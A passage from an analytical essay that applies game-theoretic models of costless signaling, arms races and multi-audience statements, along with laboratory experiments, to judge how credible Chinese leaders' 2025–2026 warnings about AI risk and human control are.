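Nobody can observe a government's true level of concern, so researchers have tested the model on people whose private information they could control. The best-known test is by Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2006. Most of their participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed one player a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). That player sent a message about it to a second player, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9.

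The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded that number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Both players knew the bias, which Cai and Wang set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium.

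| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Secret number and receiver's choice: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, senders revealed more than the theory predicts. With a bias of 4, messages should have carried no information about the number, but they still carried some. When senders in those rounds claimed to have a 5, the true number averaged 3.25. They exaggerated consistently enough that a careful receiver could correct for it.

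Receivers didn't correct for it well. With a bias of 4, they averaged about 66 points a round, when they could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They trusted the senders too much, and the senders gained from it. At the three smaller biases, the receivers averaged between 84 and 102 points, so listening clearly helped them. A foreign government could likewise read too much into a Chinese statement, even one that was informative.

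Cai and Wang attribute the excess honesty to differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Slightly more calculating senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and slightly more calculating receivers subtracted the bias. Players showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, later found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

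All this is weak evidence about states. The American students were playing strangers for an average of between 10 and 32 dollars a session, and some probably told the truth because it was easiest. A Politburo speech goes through many drafts, and its writers have time to consider how foreigners will react. That should remove much of the naive honesty that Cai and Wang found. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which may encourage honesty or make a successful deception more valuable.

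Receivers in the laboratory also had two advantages that foreign ministries lack. They learned the secret number after every round, whereas outsiders may never learn what Xi believed in July 2026. They also knew exactly how biased the senders were. The finding that messages become less informative as interests diverge requires only that speakers respond to incentives, so it is more likely to hold for states than the finding that speakers are too honest.

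### When the listener does not know the bias

The most serious objection to applying the model is that no one can tell a foreign government how biased China is. Chinese officials often say that AI risk is a common problem for humanity, which amounts to claiming that b is small. But that claim fails Farrell and Rabin's test, because China would want the foreign government to believe that their interests matched even if it shared none of that government's worries.

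Talk can still carry information when the foreign government is uncertain about China's bias. Suppose it thinks China is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.40, and China can send only a mild or a strong message. A biased China always sends the strong message, while an unbiased China sends it only if its concern is above about 0.38. By the same equations, the foreign government should invest 0.57 after a strong message and 0.19 after a mild one, compared with 0.50 if it received no message.

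So a strong warning changes the listener's investment much less than a mild statement does. If the foreign government thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that China was unbiased, a strong warning would raise its investment to 0.51, while a mild statement would lower it to 0.17. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe a related result by Morgan and Stocken, who found that when a listener is unsure of the speaker's motives, an unbiased speaker can reveal low values exactly but not high ones.

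For China, this means the sceptics are nearly right about warnings but wrong about statements in general. This reasoning assumes that any bias is towards sounding worried, which may not have been true of the officials promoting AI to foreign guests in 2025.

It can even help if the listener doesn't know the speaker's bias. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared experts who must reveal their bias with experts who need not, and found many situations in which both sides did better without disclosure. One reason is that a very biased expert can communicate more precisely when the listener can't identify him as one. But in a laboratory test by Minozzi and Woon (2016), reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders whose preferences were private competed to influence one receiver, and they exaggerated more and more as the experiment went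 on. This setup is closer to diplomacy than Cai and Wang's game, though the players again had far less at stake than governments do.

A foreign government can estimate the bias without relying on what China says. Its own scientists can judge whether a pandemic that began with a misused AI model would reach China, and its trade officials can judge what Beijing would gain from weaker export controls. This works fairly well for misuse but less well for loss of control, because experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and a government can't tell what China has to lose from a danger that the government itself doesn't understand.

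It can also ask Chinese officials to compare dangers instead of asking how worried they are. Wolitzky cites an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If he says which, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an official who wanted as much cooperation as possible, on any subject, could truthfully say whether Beijing worried more about biological weapons or about runaway systems. Wolitzky warns that such honesty may be fragile, because it depends on the speaker not caring which option the listener picks. If Beijing expected talks on biological weapons to lead to demands for access to its laboratories, its ranking would be no more reliable than its general warnings.

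## Whether reassuring words can prevent an AI arms race

In the models so far, China makes a statement and a foreign government responds. In an arms race, both governments make statements and then both act, and each may badly want to know what the other will do. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that costless statements can sometimes prevent an arms race that would otherwise be certain.

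In their game, two states decide at the same time whether to arm. Arming has a cost c. A state that arms alone also gains an advantage µ, while the unarmed state loses d.

| | Rival arms | Rival stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| State arms | −c | µ − c |
| State stays unarmed | −d | 0 |

The cost of arming, c, includes whatever else the leader would rather have done with the money, and it is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons. A state's c is its type, and each state knows its own but not its rival's. For AI, arming could mean pushing towards the most powerful systems as fast as possible. A leader who feared losing control of those systems would count that danger as a cost, so a concerned state has a high c.

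### How fear spreads

Suppose that µ is 1, d is 10, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. One state in nine has a cost below 1 and arms whatever its rival does, because the advantage of arming alone exceeds the cost. All the others would most like neither side to arm, and if two of them could see each other's costs, both could safely stay unarmed. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, in which each side wants to match the other's choice.

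But the states can't see each other's costs. A state that puts the chance of its rival arming at p should arm if its own cost is below a cut-off:

cut-off = µ(1 − p) + dp = 1 + 9p

Every state knows that at least one rival in nine will arm, which raises the cut-off from 1 to 2. States with costs between 1 and 2 therefore arm in self-defence. Every state can work this out, so it expects two rivals in nine to arm, and the cut-off rises to 3. The cut-off keeps rising in this way until it reaches 9 and every state arms. Even a state with a cost of 9 arms, because it would lose 10 if it were unarmed and its rival were armed.

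No state in this example is irrational or misinformed about the odds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the race is the only equilibrium if, for every possible cost, d times the share of states with lower costs is at least that cost. The example meets this condition, and would still meet it if only one state in a thousand were determined to arm.

The fear stops spreading if some states would never arm. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) allows for such states in a simpler version of the model. If the cost of arming in the example ranged from 0 to 12, one state in six would find arming worse than being caught unarmed. The cut-off would then settle at 4, and only a third of states would arm. A government certain that its own AI would destroy it might be one that never arms.

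### How two words can stop the race

The two states could tell each other what they intend before they decide. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is especially unlikely to help in a stag hunt, because each side wants the other to hold back, no matter what it plans to do itself. So each side would say whatever worked best, true or not, as in Fearon's model.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before it acts. They show that the obvious arrangement, in which tougher states say Hawk and more peaceful ones say Dove, fails for much the reason Aumann gave, and ends in an arms race whatever anyone says. States can avoid the race if the toughest and the most peaceful both say Dove and a group in between says Hawk.

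This arrangement works only if few states would arm whatever the other side does. With the numbers in the example, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have no solution, so these messages cannot prevent the race. For a solution to exist, the advantage from arming alone would have to fall from 1 to below about 0.86. The table shows what happens if it is 0.1, so that only one state in 90 would arm regardless.

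| Group | Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | Arms if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 1.79 | 20% | Dove | always |
| Fairly tough | 1.79 to 2.17 | 4% | Hawk | rival says Dove |
| Normal | above 2.17 | 76% | Dove | rival says Hawk |

The very tough states will arm anyway, so they only want to keep their rivals unarmed. If they say Dove, 76% of rivals stay unarmed, compared with 4% if they say Hawk. Normal states say Dove because it lets them live in peace with other normal states, although one rival in five will take advantage of them. A normal state with a cost of 5 loses about 2.2 on average by saying Dove and 4.8 by saying Hawk.

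Fairly tough states mostly want to avoid guessing wrong. If they say Hawk, they know exactly what the rival will do, because a rival that also said Hawk will stay unarmed and one that said Dove will arm. This answers Aumann's objection, because these states will accept a greater chance that the rival arms in order to know whether it will. But their preference is slight. A state with a cost of 2 loses 1.915 on average by saying Hawk and 1.924 by saying Dove and then arming, and no real government can measure its interests that finely.

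The small group in the middle says Hawk, so when two states both say Dove, each is reassured that the other isn't in that group. Each then puts the chance that the other will arm at 21%, which makes arming worthwhile only for a state with a cost below 2.15. Fear would otherwise have pushed the middle group into arming next, because its costs are just above those of the very tough group. With the middle group absent, the fear doesn't spread to states with higher costs.

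Without the messages, both states would always arm. With them, neither arms 58% of the time, one arms alone 30% of the time, and both arm 12% of the time. If the advantage from arming alone were 0.01, neither would arm 82% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race approaches zero as this advantage approaches zero.

Yet a state that hears "Dove" learns very little about its rival. Its estimate of the probability that the rival is very tough rises only from 20% to 21%. Judged by its likelihood ratio, the message is almost no evidence of good intentions, but it can still change what both sides do. China and the United States could therefore gain from exchanging reassurances even if neither learned much about the other's sincerity.

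The danger is that the most aggressive states sound exactly like the most peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord as an example, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's. British leaders knew they might be wrong to trust him but thought it worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström suggest the 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of sincere words on both sides. They chose both cases knowing how each had ended, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

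Chinese leaders haven't yet said Dove in this sense. Xi warned about the danger of losing control of AI, but he still wanted it to advance quickly. To send the model's Dove message, China would have to state its own plans, for instance that its laboratories would not train a certain kind of system if American laboratories did not. Washington would also have to reply with a similar statement.

### When promises of restraint fail

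If the advantage of arming when a rival does not is greater than any state's cost of arming, every state will arm regardless of what its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming even though both would be better off if neither did. A promise of restraint changes nothing, because a state would arm even if it believed its rival's promise.

In July 1914, Russia mobilized its army and assured Germany that the move was not directed against it. Germany attacked France anyway, because its war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before the Russian army was ready. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their results about talk don't apply to wars in which the side that strikes first has a large advantage.

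Promises can also backfire. In a stag hunt, a state is more inclined to arm if it expects its rival to arm, and economists call such actions strategic complements. If that expectation makes a state less inclined to arm, the actions are strategic substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, give the example of two countries that can each send soldiers into a disputed territory. A country that goes in alone takes the land easily, but if both go in, they may end up in a war that neither thinks the land is worth. This is the game of chicken, and a country that promises to stay out encourages the other to take the territory.

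Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that talk is more likely to help when each player wants to do more if the other does more (strategic complements) than when each wants to do less (strategic substitutes). They also found that limits on what the players can do make talk less informative and put the more limited player at a disadvantage. Export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so if China promised to hold back, it would be hard to tell whether it was choosing to or was unable to go faster.

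Third parties can use costless words to push both sides to arm. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, adds an extremist to a model of two rival leaders. The extremist knows how hawkish his own country's leader is and makes a public statement before the two leaders act. Everyone knows that he wants his country to be aggressive. He speaks up when his leader is a moderate who would arm only out of fear. The rival expects the statement to frighten the moderate into arming, and therefore arms. The moderate expects this and arms too.

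The provocateur raises the risk of conflict even when he says nothing. The rival infers from his silence that the leader is not one of these easily frightened moderates, and so sees the leader as more dangerous. Everyone else, including the most hawkish leaders, would be better off without the provocateur. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a general or company head who wants a faster national programme, knows what his government is thinking, and publicly announces that the race has begun.

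If AI development were a game of chicken, the extremist who could change the outcome would be a pacifist. His campaign for restraint would embolden the rival country, and his own leader would back down to avoid a clash. Trump's complaint in September 2026 that critics of AI might be helping China makes sense in such a game. Baliga and Sjöström find that a known pacifist has no influence in a stag hunt.

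### Which game an AI race resembles

Opponents of a pause on AI usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. After a campaign in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. He cited a roadmap to superintelligence by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, which included more than $53 billion of investment. But Wu made his plans while American companies were racing. Both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma, and they also race in a stag hunt if each fears the other will, so we can't tell from the investment which game China is playing. We would learn more from knowing what Wu would do if the Americans stopped.

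Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state would rather cooperate than race, but is better off racing if its rival does. If they are right, distrust is the obstacle to a pause, and reassurance could in principle remove it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each description applies. In their model, two states either race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both sides equally. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The outcome depends largely on how bad loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. When the rivals are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their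 formulas give these ranges:

| Harm from loss of control, as a multiple of the gain from a safe win | What each state does | Can reassurance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races even if the rival pauses | No |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Does whatever it expects the rival to do | Yes |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses even if the rival races | It isn't needed |

The calculation assumes that a lead in capability usually decides the race. If the loser also kept 30% of the benefits, the middle range would run from about 0.8 to 5.9, so a pause would become possible with less fear. If one state were so far ahead that it would win about four times in five when both behaved alike, the middle range would disappear. The leader might then pause because it feared disaster and expected to win anyway, while the follower raced in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this case subversion. Reassurance is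 therefore most useful when the two states are nearly equal, which is also when they have the most to fear from each other.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which ran the October 2025 campaign. The 15% figure is their own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that loss of control would be equally harmful to both states, and they leave differences in belief to later work, though foreigners want to learn from Chinese statements how harmful Chinese leaders think it would be. Aumann's objection applies fully to a leader who put the harm at 1 on this scale, because he would intend to race whatever happened and would want Washington to think he put it at 5.

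Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. But most of their evidence is American or British, including US opinion polls and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025. They have little evidence from China beyond its signature on the Bletchley Declaration.

How much a state would gain by winning is just as uncertain. Some writers expect powerful AI to give its first owner lasting dominance over every rival, including nuclear powers. A government that believed them would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that such dominance is technically possible, but they take the fear of it seriously because it could tempt a rival to start a war before the other state became dominant. They ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful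 AI to threaten their survival.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with reassuring rivals. First, a country that behaves well while others can resist it may behave differently once they can't, when the rewards of breaking its word might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. Second, its leaders may change, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. Both difficulties would apply equally to a promise from Beijing. But Patell and Guest point out that rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible and whether the United States would achieve it, so a modest increase in their trust might be enough to prevent a war.

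A state can make a promise about how it would use a lead without promising not to seek one. If rivals believed that promise, it would reduce d, the loss from being the only one unarmed. In the first worked example, every state armed because d was 10. If d were 5 and everything else stayed the same, the cut-off would settle at 1.8 and only one state in five would arm. Such a promise could therefore slow a race even if neither side promised to stop.

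A stag hunt with hidden types seems the best description of the present race, because some leaders may expect a decisive victory and others a disaster, and neither government can be sure which kind of leader the other has. But Baliga and Sjöström's hopeful result holds only if leaders who would race regardless are very rare. With so much money and power at stake, the proportion is probably much higher than one in 90. Promises are therefore unlikely to prevent a race without measures that make racing alone less rewarding, such as sharing the benefits of AI or inspecting each other's laboratories.

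### Threats and reassurances in experiments

Costless statements can threaten or reassure. A government has reason to demand better evidence for a reassurance than for a threat, because wrongly believing a reassurance may leave it defenceless, while wrongly believing a threat means giving up something it could have had. Most of China's statements on AI risk are closer to reassurances.

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested whether costless threats deter challengers in a game that students played for money. Each defender faced eight challengers, one after another. Each challenger decided whether to enter, and if one did, the defender either fought or gave in. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting, while the rest earned more by giving in. Challengers did not know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

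In some rounds the defender could first send a message saying whether he would fight. Only the current challenger saw it, so a bluff could not damage the defender's reputation with later challengers. In theory the message should have made no difference, because every defender would threaten to fight. But 83% of first challengers entered when there were no messages, compared with 38% when the defender sent a threat.

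Threats also seemed to affect the people who made them. Weak defenders were more likely to fight the first challenger after threatening to. Even among defenders who had already given in to someone, 17% fought after a threat, compared with fewer than 3% when there were no messages. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed a challenger that the defender understood the game. They also consider that people may like to keep their word.

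The effect on challengers faded quickly. By the later rounds they could judge a defender by what he had done, and threats made them slightly more likely to challenge him if he had never backed down. The experiment may also overstate the initial effect. All the students played without messages first, and in theory nobody should challenge an untested defender early on, so some of the fall from 83% to 38% could be due to practice.

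Reassurance has more evidence behind it. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gained by being selfish but everyone did better if all cooperated. Letting people communicate raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to lift an average participant above 84% of those who could not communicate. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations when people talked face to face and 0.46 when they communicated in other ways. It was also stronger in larger groups.

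These results contradict the claim that words change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, at least for ordinary people playing for small sums. Some participants presumably felt bound by what they had said face to face. A head of government who is responsible for his country's security may feel less bound by his words, and his successor may not feel bound by them at all.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication failed to increase cooperation, and some reduced it. Cooperation even fell when players could publicly commit to an action, which should have made their words more believable. A speech at a conference in Shanghai resembles those public statements more than the face-to-face talks that worked best in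 Balliet's review.

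## One statement heard by several audiences

When Xi warns in public about losing control of AI, American officials hear him, and so do Chinese ministries, AI companies and army officers. A leader who only wants to impress foreigners may not want his own officials to act on what he says. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that adding a second audience for the same statement can either create or destroy its credibility.

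### How a second listener can make a warning credible

In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true and two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, wants the one that suits the true situation, and doesn't care what the other listener does. The speaker cares about both choices. His messages cost nothing, and he can talk to each listener privately or to both at once.

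Suppose China's leaders, who may or may not be concerned about AI risk, make a statement heard by both foreign governments and China's own officials and companies. The table shows, with invented numbers, how much the leaders would gain by telling a trusting audience the truth instead of the opposite.

| Leaders' true view | Gain from foreign governments | Gain from Chinese officials and companies | Total in public |
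|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Unconcerned | −2 | 4 | 2 |

In private talks with foreigners, unconcerned leaders would lose 2 by admitting it, because foreigners would stop treating China as a responsible power. They would therefore claim to be worried, as concerned leaders would, and the foreigners would learn nothing. In private talks with Chinese officials, concerned leaders would lose 1 by admitting their fears, perhaps because officials would overreact and stifle the industry. Both kinds of leaders would therefore tell officials to press ahead, and the officials would learn nothing.

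In public, the leaders have to give both audiences the same message. Unconcerned leaders who pretended to worry would avoid losing 2 abroad but lose 4 at home, because Chinese companies would slow down for no good reason. Concerned leaders who pretended not to worry would save 1 at home but lose 3 abroad. In either case, honesty leaves the leaders better off by 2, so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

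Sometimes only one of the audiences gives the speaker a reason to be honest. A worried leadership would normally want its ministries to know, so the −1 in the table might really be positive. Chinese officials could then believe what their leaders told them in private, and a public statement would be credible to foreigners too because those officials would also hear it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, and it is probably closer to China's situation. They also prove that if honesty is in the speaker's interest with each listener in private, it must be in public too, though the reverse doesn't hold.

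This depends on how much an unconcerned leadership would dislike caution at home. If it gained only 1 instead of 4 from telling officials the truth, it would do better to feign concern in public, and foreigners would be right to ignore its statements. Foreigners therefore learn no more from a public warning that no Chinese ministry or company acts on than from a private one.

### How a second listener can destroy credibility

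Suppose Washington hears a rumour that an AI system has escaped its controls at a Chinese laboratory, and privately asks Beijing whether it is true. If it is, China gains 2 by admitting it, because American experts can help. If it is false, China gains 1 by denying it. Washington can believe either answer because China gains by telling the truth in both cases.

Now suppose a reporter asks the same question at a televised press conference. The leaders would lose 5 in public confidence at home by admitting a real escape and gain 3 by truthfully denying a false rumour. Adding the gains from Washington gives totals of −3 and 4. The leaders would deny the rumour whether or not it was true, so Washington would learn nothing from the denial. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that summits and treaty talks may work this way, and that negotiating entirely in public could leave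 "only vacuous posturing".

A speaker may also prefer to tell neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who has one promotion to give and wants both candidates to stay with the firm. Both stay if each thinks she has a fair chance, but if the boss says who will get the promotion, the other candidate leaves.

Chinese leaders could face the same temptation. Suppose that, without a clear statement, foreigners would treat China as concerned while Chinese companies would press ahead. With the numbers in the table, concerned leaders would get 3 and unconcerned leaders 4 by staying vague, while both would get 2 by speaking plainly. Both would therefore prefer a phrase that each audience could read in its own way, even though a clear public statement would be believable.

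### How students played the game

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer chose heads or tails and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported heads or tails. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, where both receivers got the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round.

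The next table covers the games in which a second receiver should have changed the sender's behavior. A truthfulness rate of 50% means that the messages carried no information. A receiver "trusted" a message when he chose the action that would be right if the message were true.

| | Mutual discipline | One-sided discipline | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful to first receiver alone | 43% | 96% | 97% |
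| Truthful to second receiver alone | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Truthful in public | 94% | 92% | 80% |
| First receiver trusted public message | 95% | 97% | 22% |
| Second receiver trusted public message | 92% | 17% | 69% |

The senders behaved much as Farrell and Gibbons's theory predicts, though in the subversion game they told the truth more often than the predicted 50%. The best support for the theory comes from the mutual discipline game, where messages that carried almost no information in private became almost entirely truthful in public.

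The receivers did worse in the one-sided discipline game, where the second receiver's interests were opposed to the sender's but the sender had more to gain from being honest with the first. The public messages were true 92% of the time, but second receivers acted on them only 17% of the time. They had trusted the same kind of sender 56% of the time in private. Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and partly ignored the other receiver.

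An American official could make the same mistake by dismissing a Chinese warning because China is a rival, without considering what effect it would have inside China. The students made fewer such mistakes with experience, but they learned the truth after every round, as Cai and Wang's players did.

### Whether Chinese readers receive the same warning

A domestic audience keeps leaders honest only if it takes their words at face value. If Chinese officials know that a statement about human control is meant for foreigners, they will ignore it, and leaders unconcerned about AI risk can make it without affecting policy at home. Leaders could also make the statement in public and privately tell ministries to disregard it. And some caution at home might suit even unconcerned leaders, because they want strict checks on chatbots for censorship.

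Xinhua included a warning about AI in its Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, which is some evidence that such warnings are not meant only for foreign audiences. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should jointly prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI and keep the technology under human control. The report gives AI its own paragraph, in which Xi also says that the countries should not be on guard against each other. An English report, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), uses the phrase "misuse and abuse", which loses some of the malice in the Chinese 恶用.

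Xinhua's Chinese account of Xi and Trump's meeting on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, also included Xi's request to keep AI under human control (杨 and 王, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). This time the request came at the end of a paragraph, after drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. The Cyberspace Administration of China posted the account on its website, so the officials who regulate Chinese chatbots, and the companies that answer to them, almost certainly saw it. But Chinese agencies routinely repost news of Xi's meetings, so the reposting is weak evidence that anyone wanted companies to change what they do.

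The wording in November was also vague enough to suit Farrell and Gibbons's boss. Xi spoke of AI's 安全 (anquan) risks, using a word that covers both safety and security. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translated this as "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Xinhua as saying "security risks". Even when a warning is published in both languages, an American engineer who reads "safety" may think of a model that resists shutdown, while a Chinese official who reads 安全 may think first of hackers or political unrest.

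Xi's message also varied with the audience. Addressing the APEC leaders earlier on 19 November, he called AI one of "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked members to encourage its broad application. The full text, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), does not mention AI risk or human control. AFP's report in The Standard quoted passages on AI from his speech the day before, and those were also about cooperation and growth.

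However, China did not keep safety off the APEC agenda. Two days before Xi's remarks, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said members were focused on the safe deployment and responsible use of AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

Xi gave his warning about AI to Trump and not to the APEC leaders, who would have been a good audience if he simply wanted foreigners to admire his caution. He may have chosen Trump because the United States is the only other country whose laboratories could do much about the danger. But he also had a reason to court Trump, whose government had tightened chip controls that week. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing needed to stop a spiral of new restrictions. A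 warning about AI was an odd way to please Trump, who was denouncing global AI rules at the same summit, so it may be slightly better evidence of concern than Xi's usual calls for human control. The focus on growth in Xi's APEC speeches is weak evidence that he is unconcerned, because APEC is mainly an economic forum.

### Chinese scientists and their readers

Chinese scientists have warned about AI for longer and in more detail than China's leaders have. If these warnings were aimed at foreigners, they would tell us little about what Chinese officials and companies hear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, argues that they are mostly meant for Chinese audiences. It covers Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Most of the statements it cites are in Chinese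 and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English.

The dates also support the argument. Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. He can hardly have written either to help a diplomatic campaign that began in 2023.

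This is good evidence that these three scientists' warnings aren't a show for foreigners. Logogram chose them because they were among the most outspoken, so they don't represent Chinese scientists in general. Logogram also concedes that some experts may talk about safety to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Even warnings to a Chinese audience aren't necessarily sincere. Zhang, for instance, may have a commercial motive, since he is chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

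The scientists differ in what they do about AI risk beyond giving lectures. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although he has said that society should invest as much in responding to the risks of AI as in developing it.

The scientists matter to foreigners trying to interpret Xi mainly because of what they have taught his domestic audience. An official who has heard Zhou or Huang speak is more likely to think of runaway AI when Xi mentions human control, and less likely to dismiss the phrase as diplomatic filler. The scientists' freedom to speak also suggests that China's leaders don't much mind Chinese people worrying about AI. But Logogram notes that experts have the most freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled, so the leaders may tolerate the warnings without agreeing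 with them.

### What each government told its own public

After the September summit, the two governments described the same agreement in different terms. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that the new name was to replace "artificial intelligence". But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used only "artificial intelligence", for both the dialogue and a new channel for reporting incidents.

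In September Xinhua reported Trump as speaking of 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, but in November it made a small concession, and its report by 杨 and 王 had him speaking of 超级智能, or super intelligence. Xi used the ordinary term on both occasions. The difference is weak evidence of how worried either man is, but it shows that two audiences can receive different versions of an agreement on even a single word. A foreigner who relied on the White House's account would have overestimated what Beijing was prepared to repeat at home.

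The accounts differed more on military AI. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The US broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In 杨 and 王's account, Xi made only his general request about human control and did not mention the armed forces.

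Xi had agreed to a firmer statement two years earlier, when he and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covered only one kind of decision, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance. But Chinese officers could read it in their own government's words, and American diplomats could quote those words back to Beijing.

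The 2026 understanding is much broader, and nobody has fixed its terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview Bessent also described it as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A rule about major operations might not cover a single drone choosing a target, as a rule about every military decision would. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on superintelligence. When asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

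The leaders could have written the understanding down. On the day Trump and Xi met, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to A News. Perhaps Xi agreed in private but didn't want to restrict his generals. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Alternatively, Xi may have made a general remark about human control and Bessent read more into it.

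Either way, a Chinese leadership unconcerned about AI risk would face no consequences at home for an understanding that its own officers hadn't read. The only detailed version comes from an American official who had his own audience and presented it on television as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The understanding is therefore much weaker evidence about China than the 2024 statement.

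Trump also seems to adjust his message to his audience. While telling the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### When private words count for more

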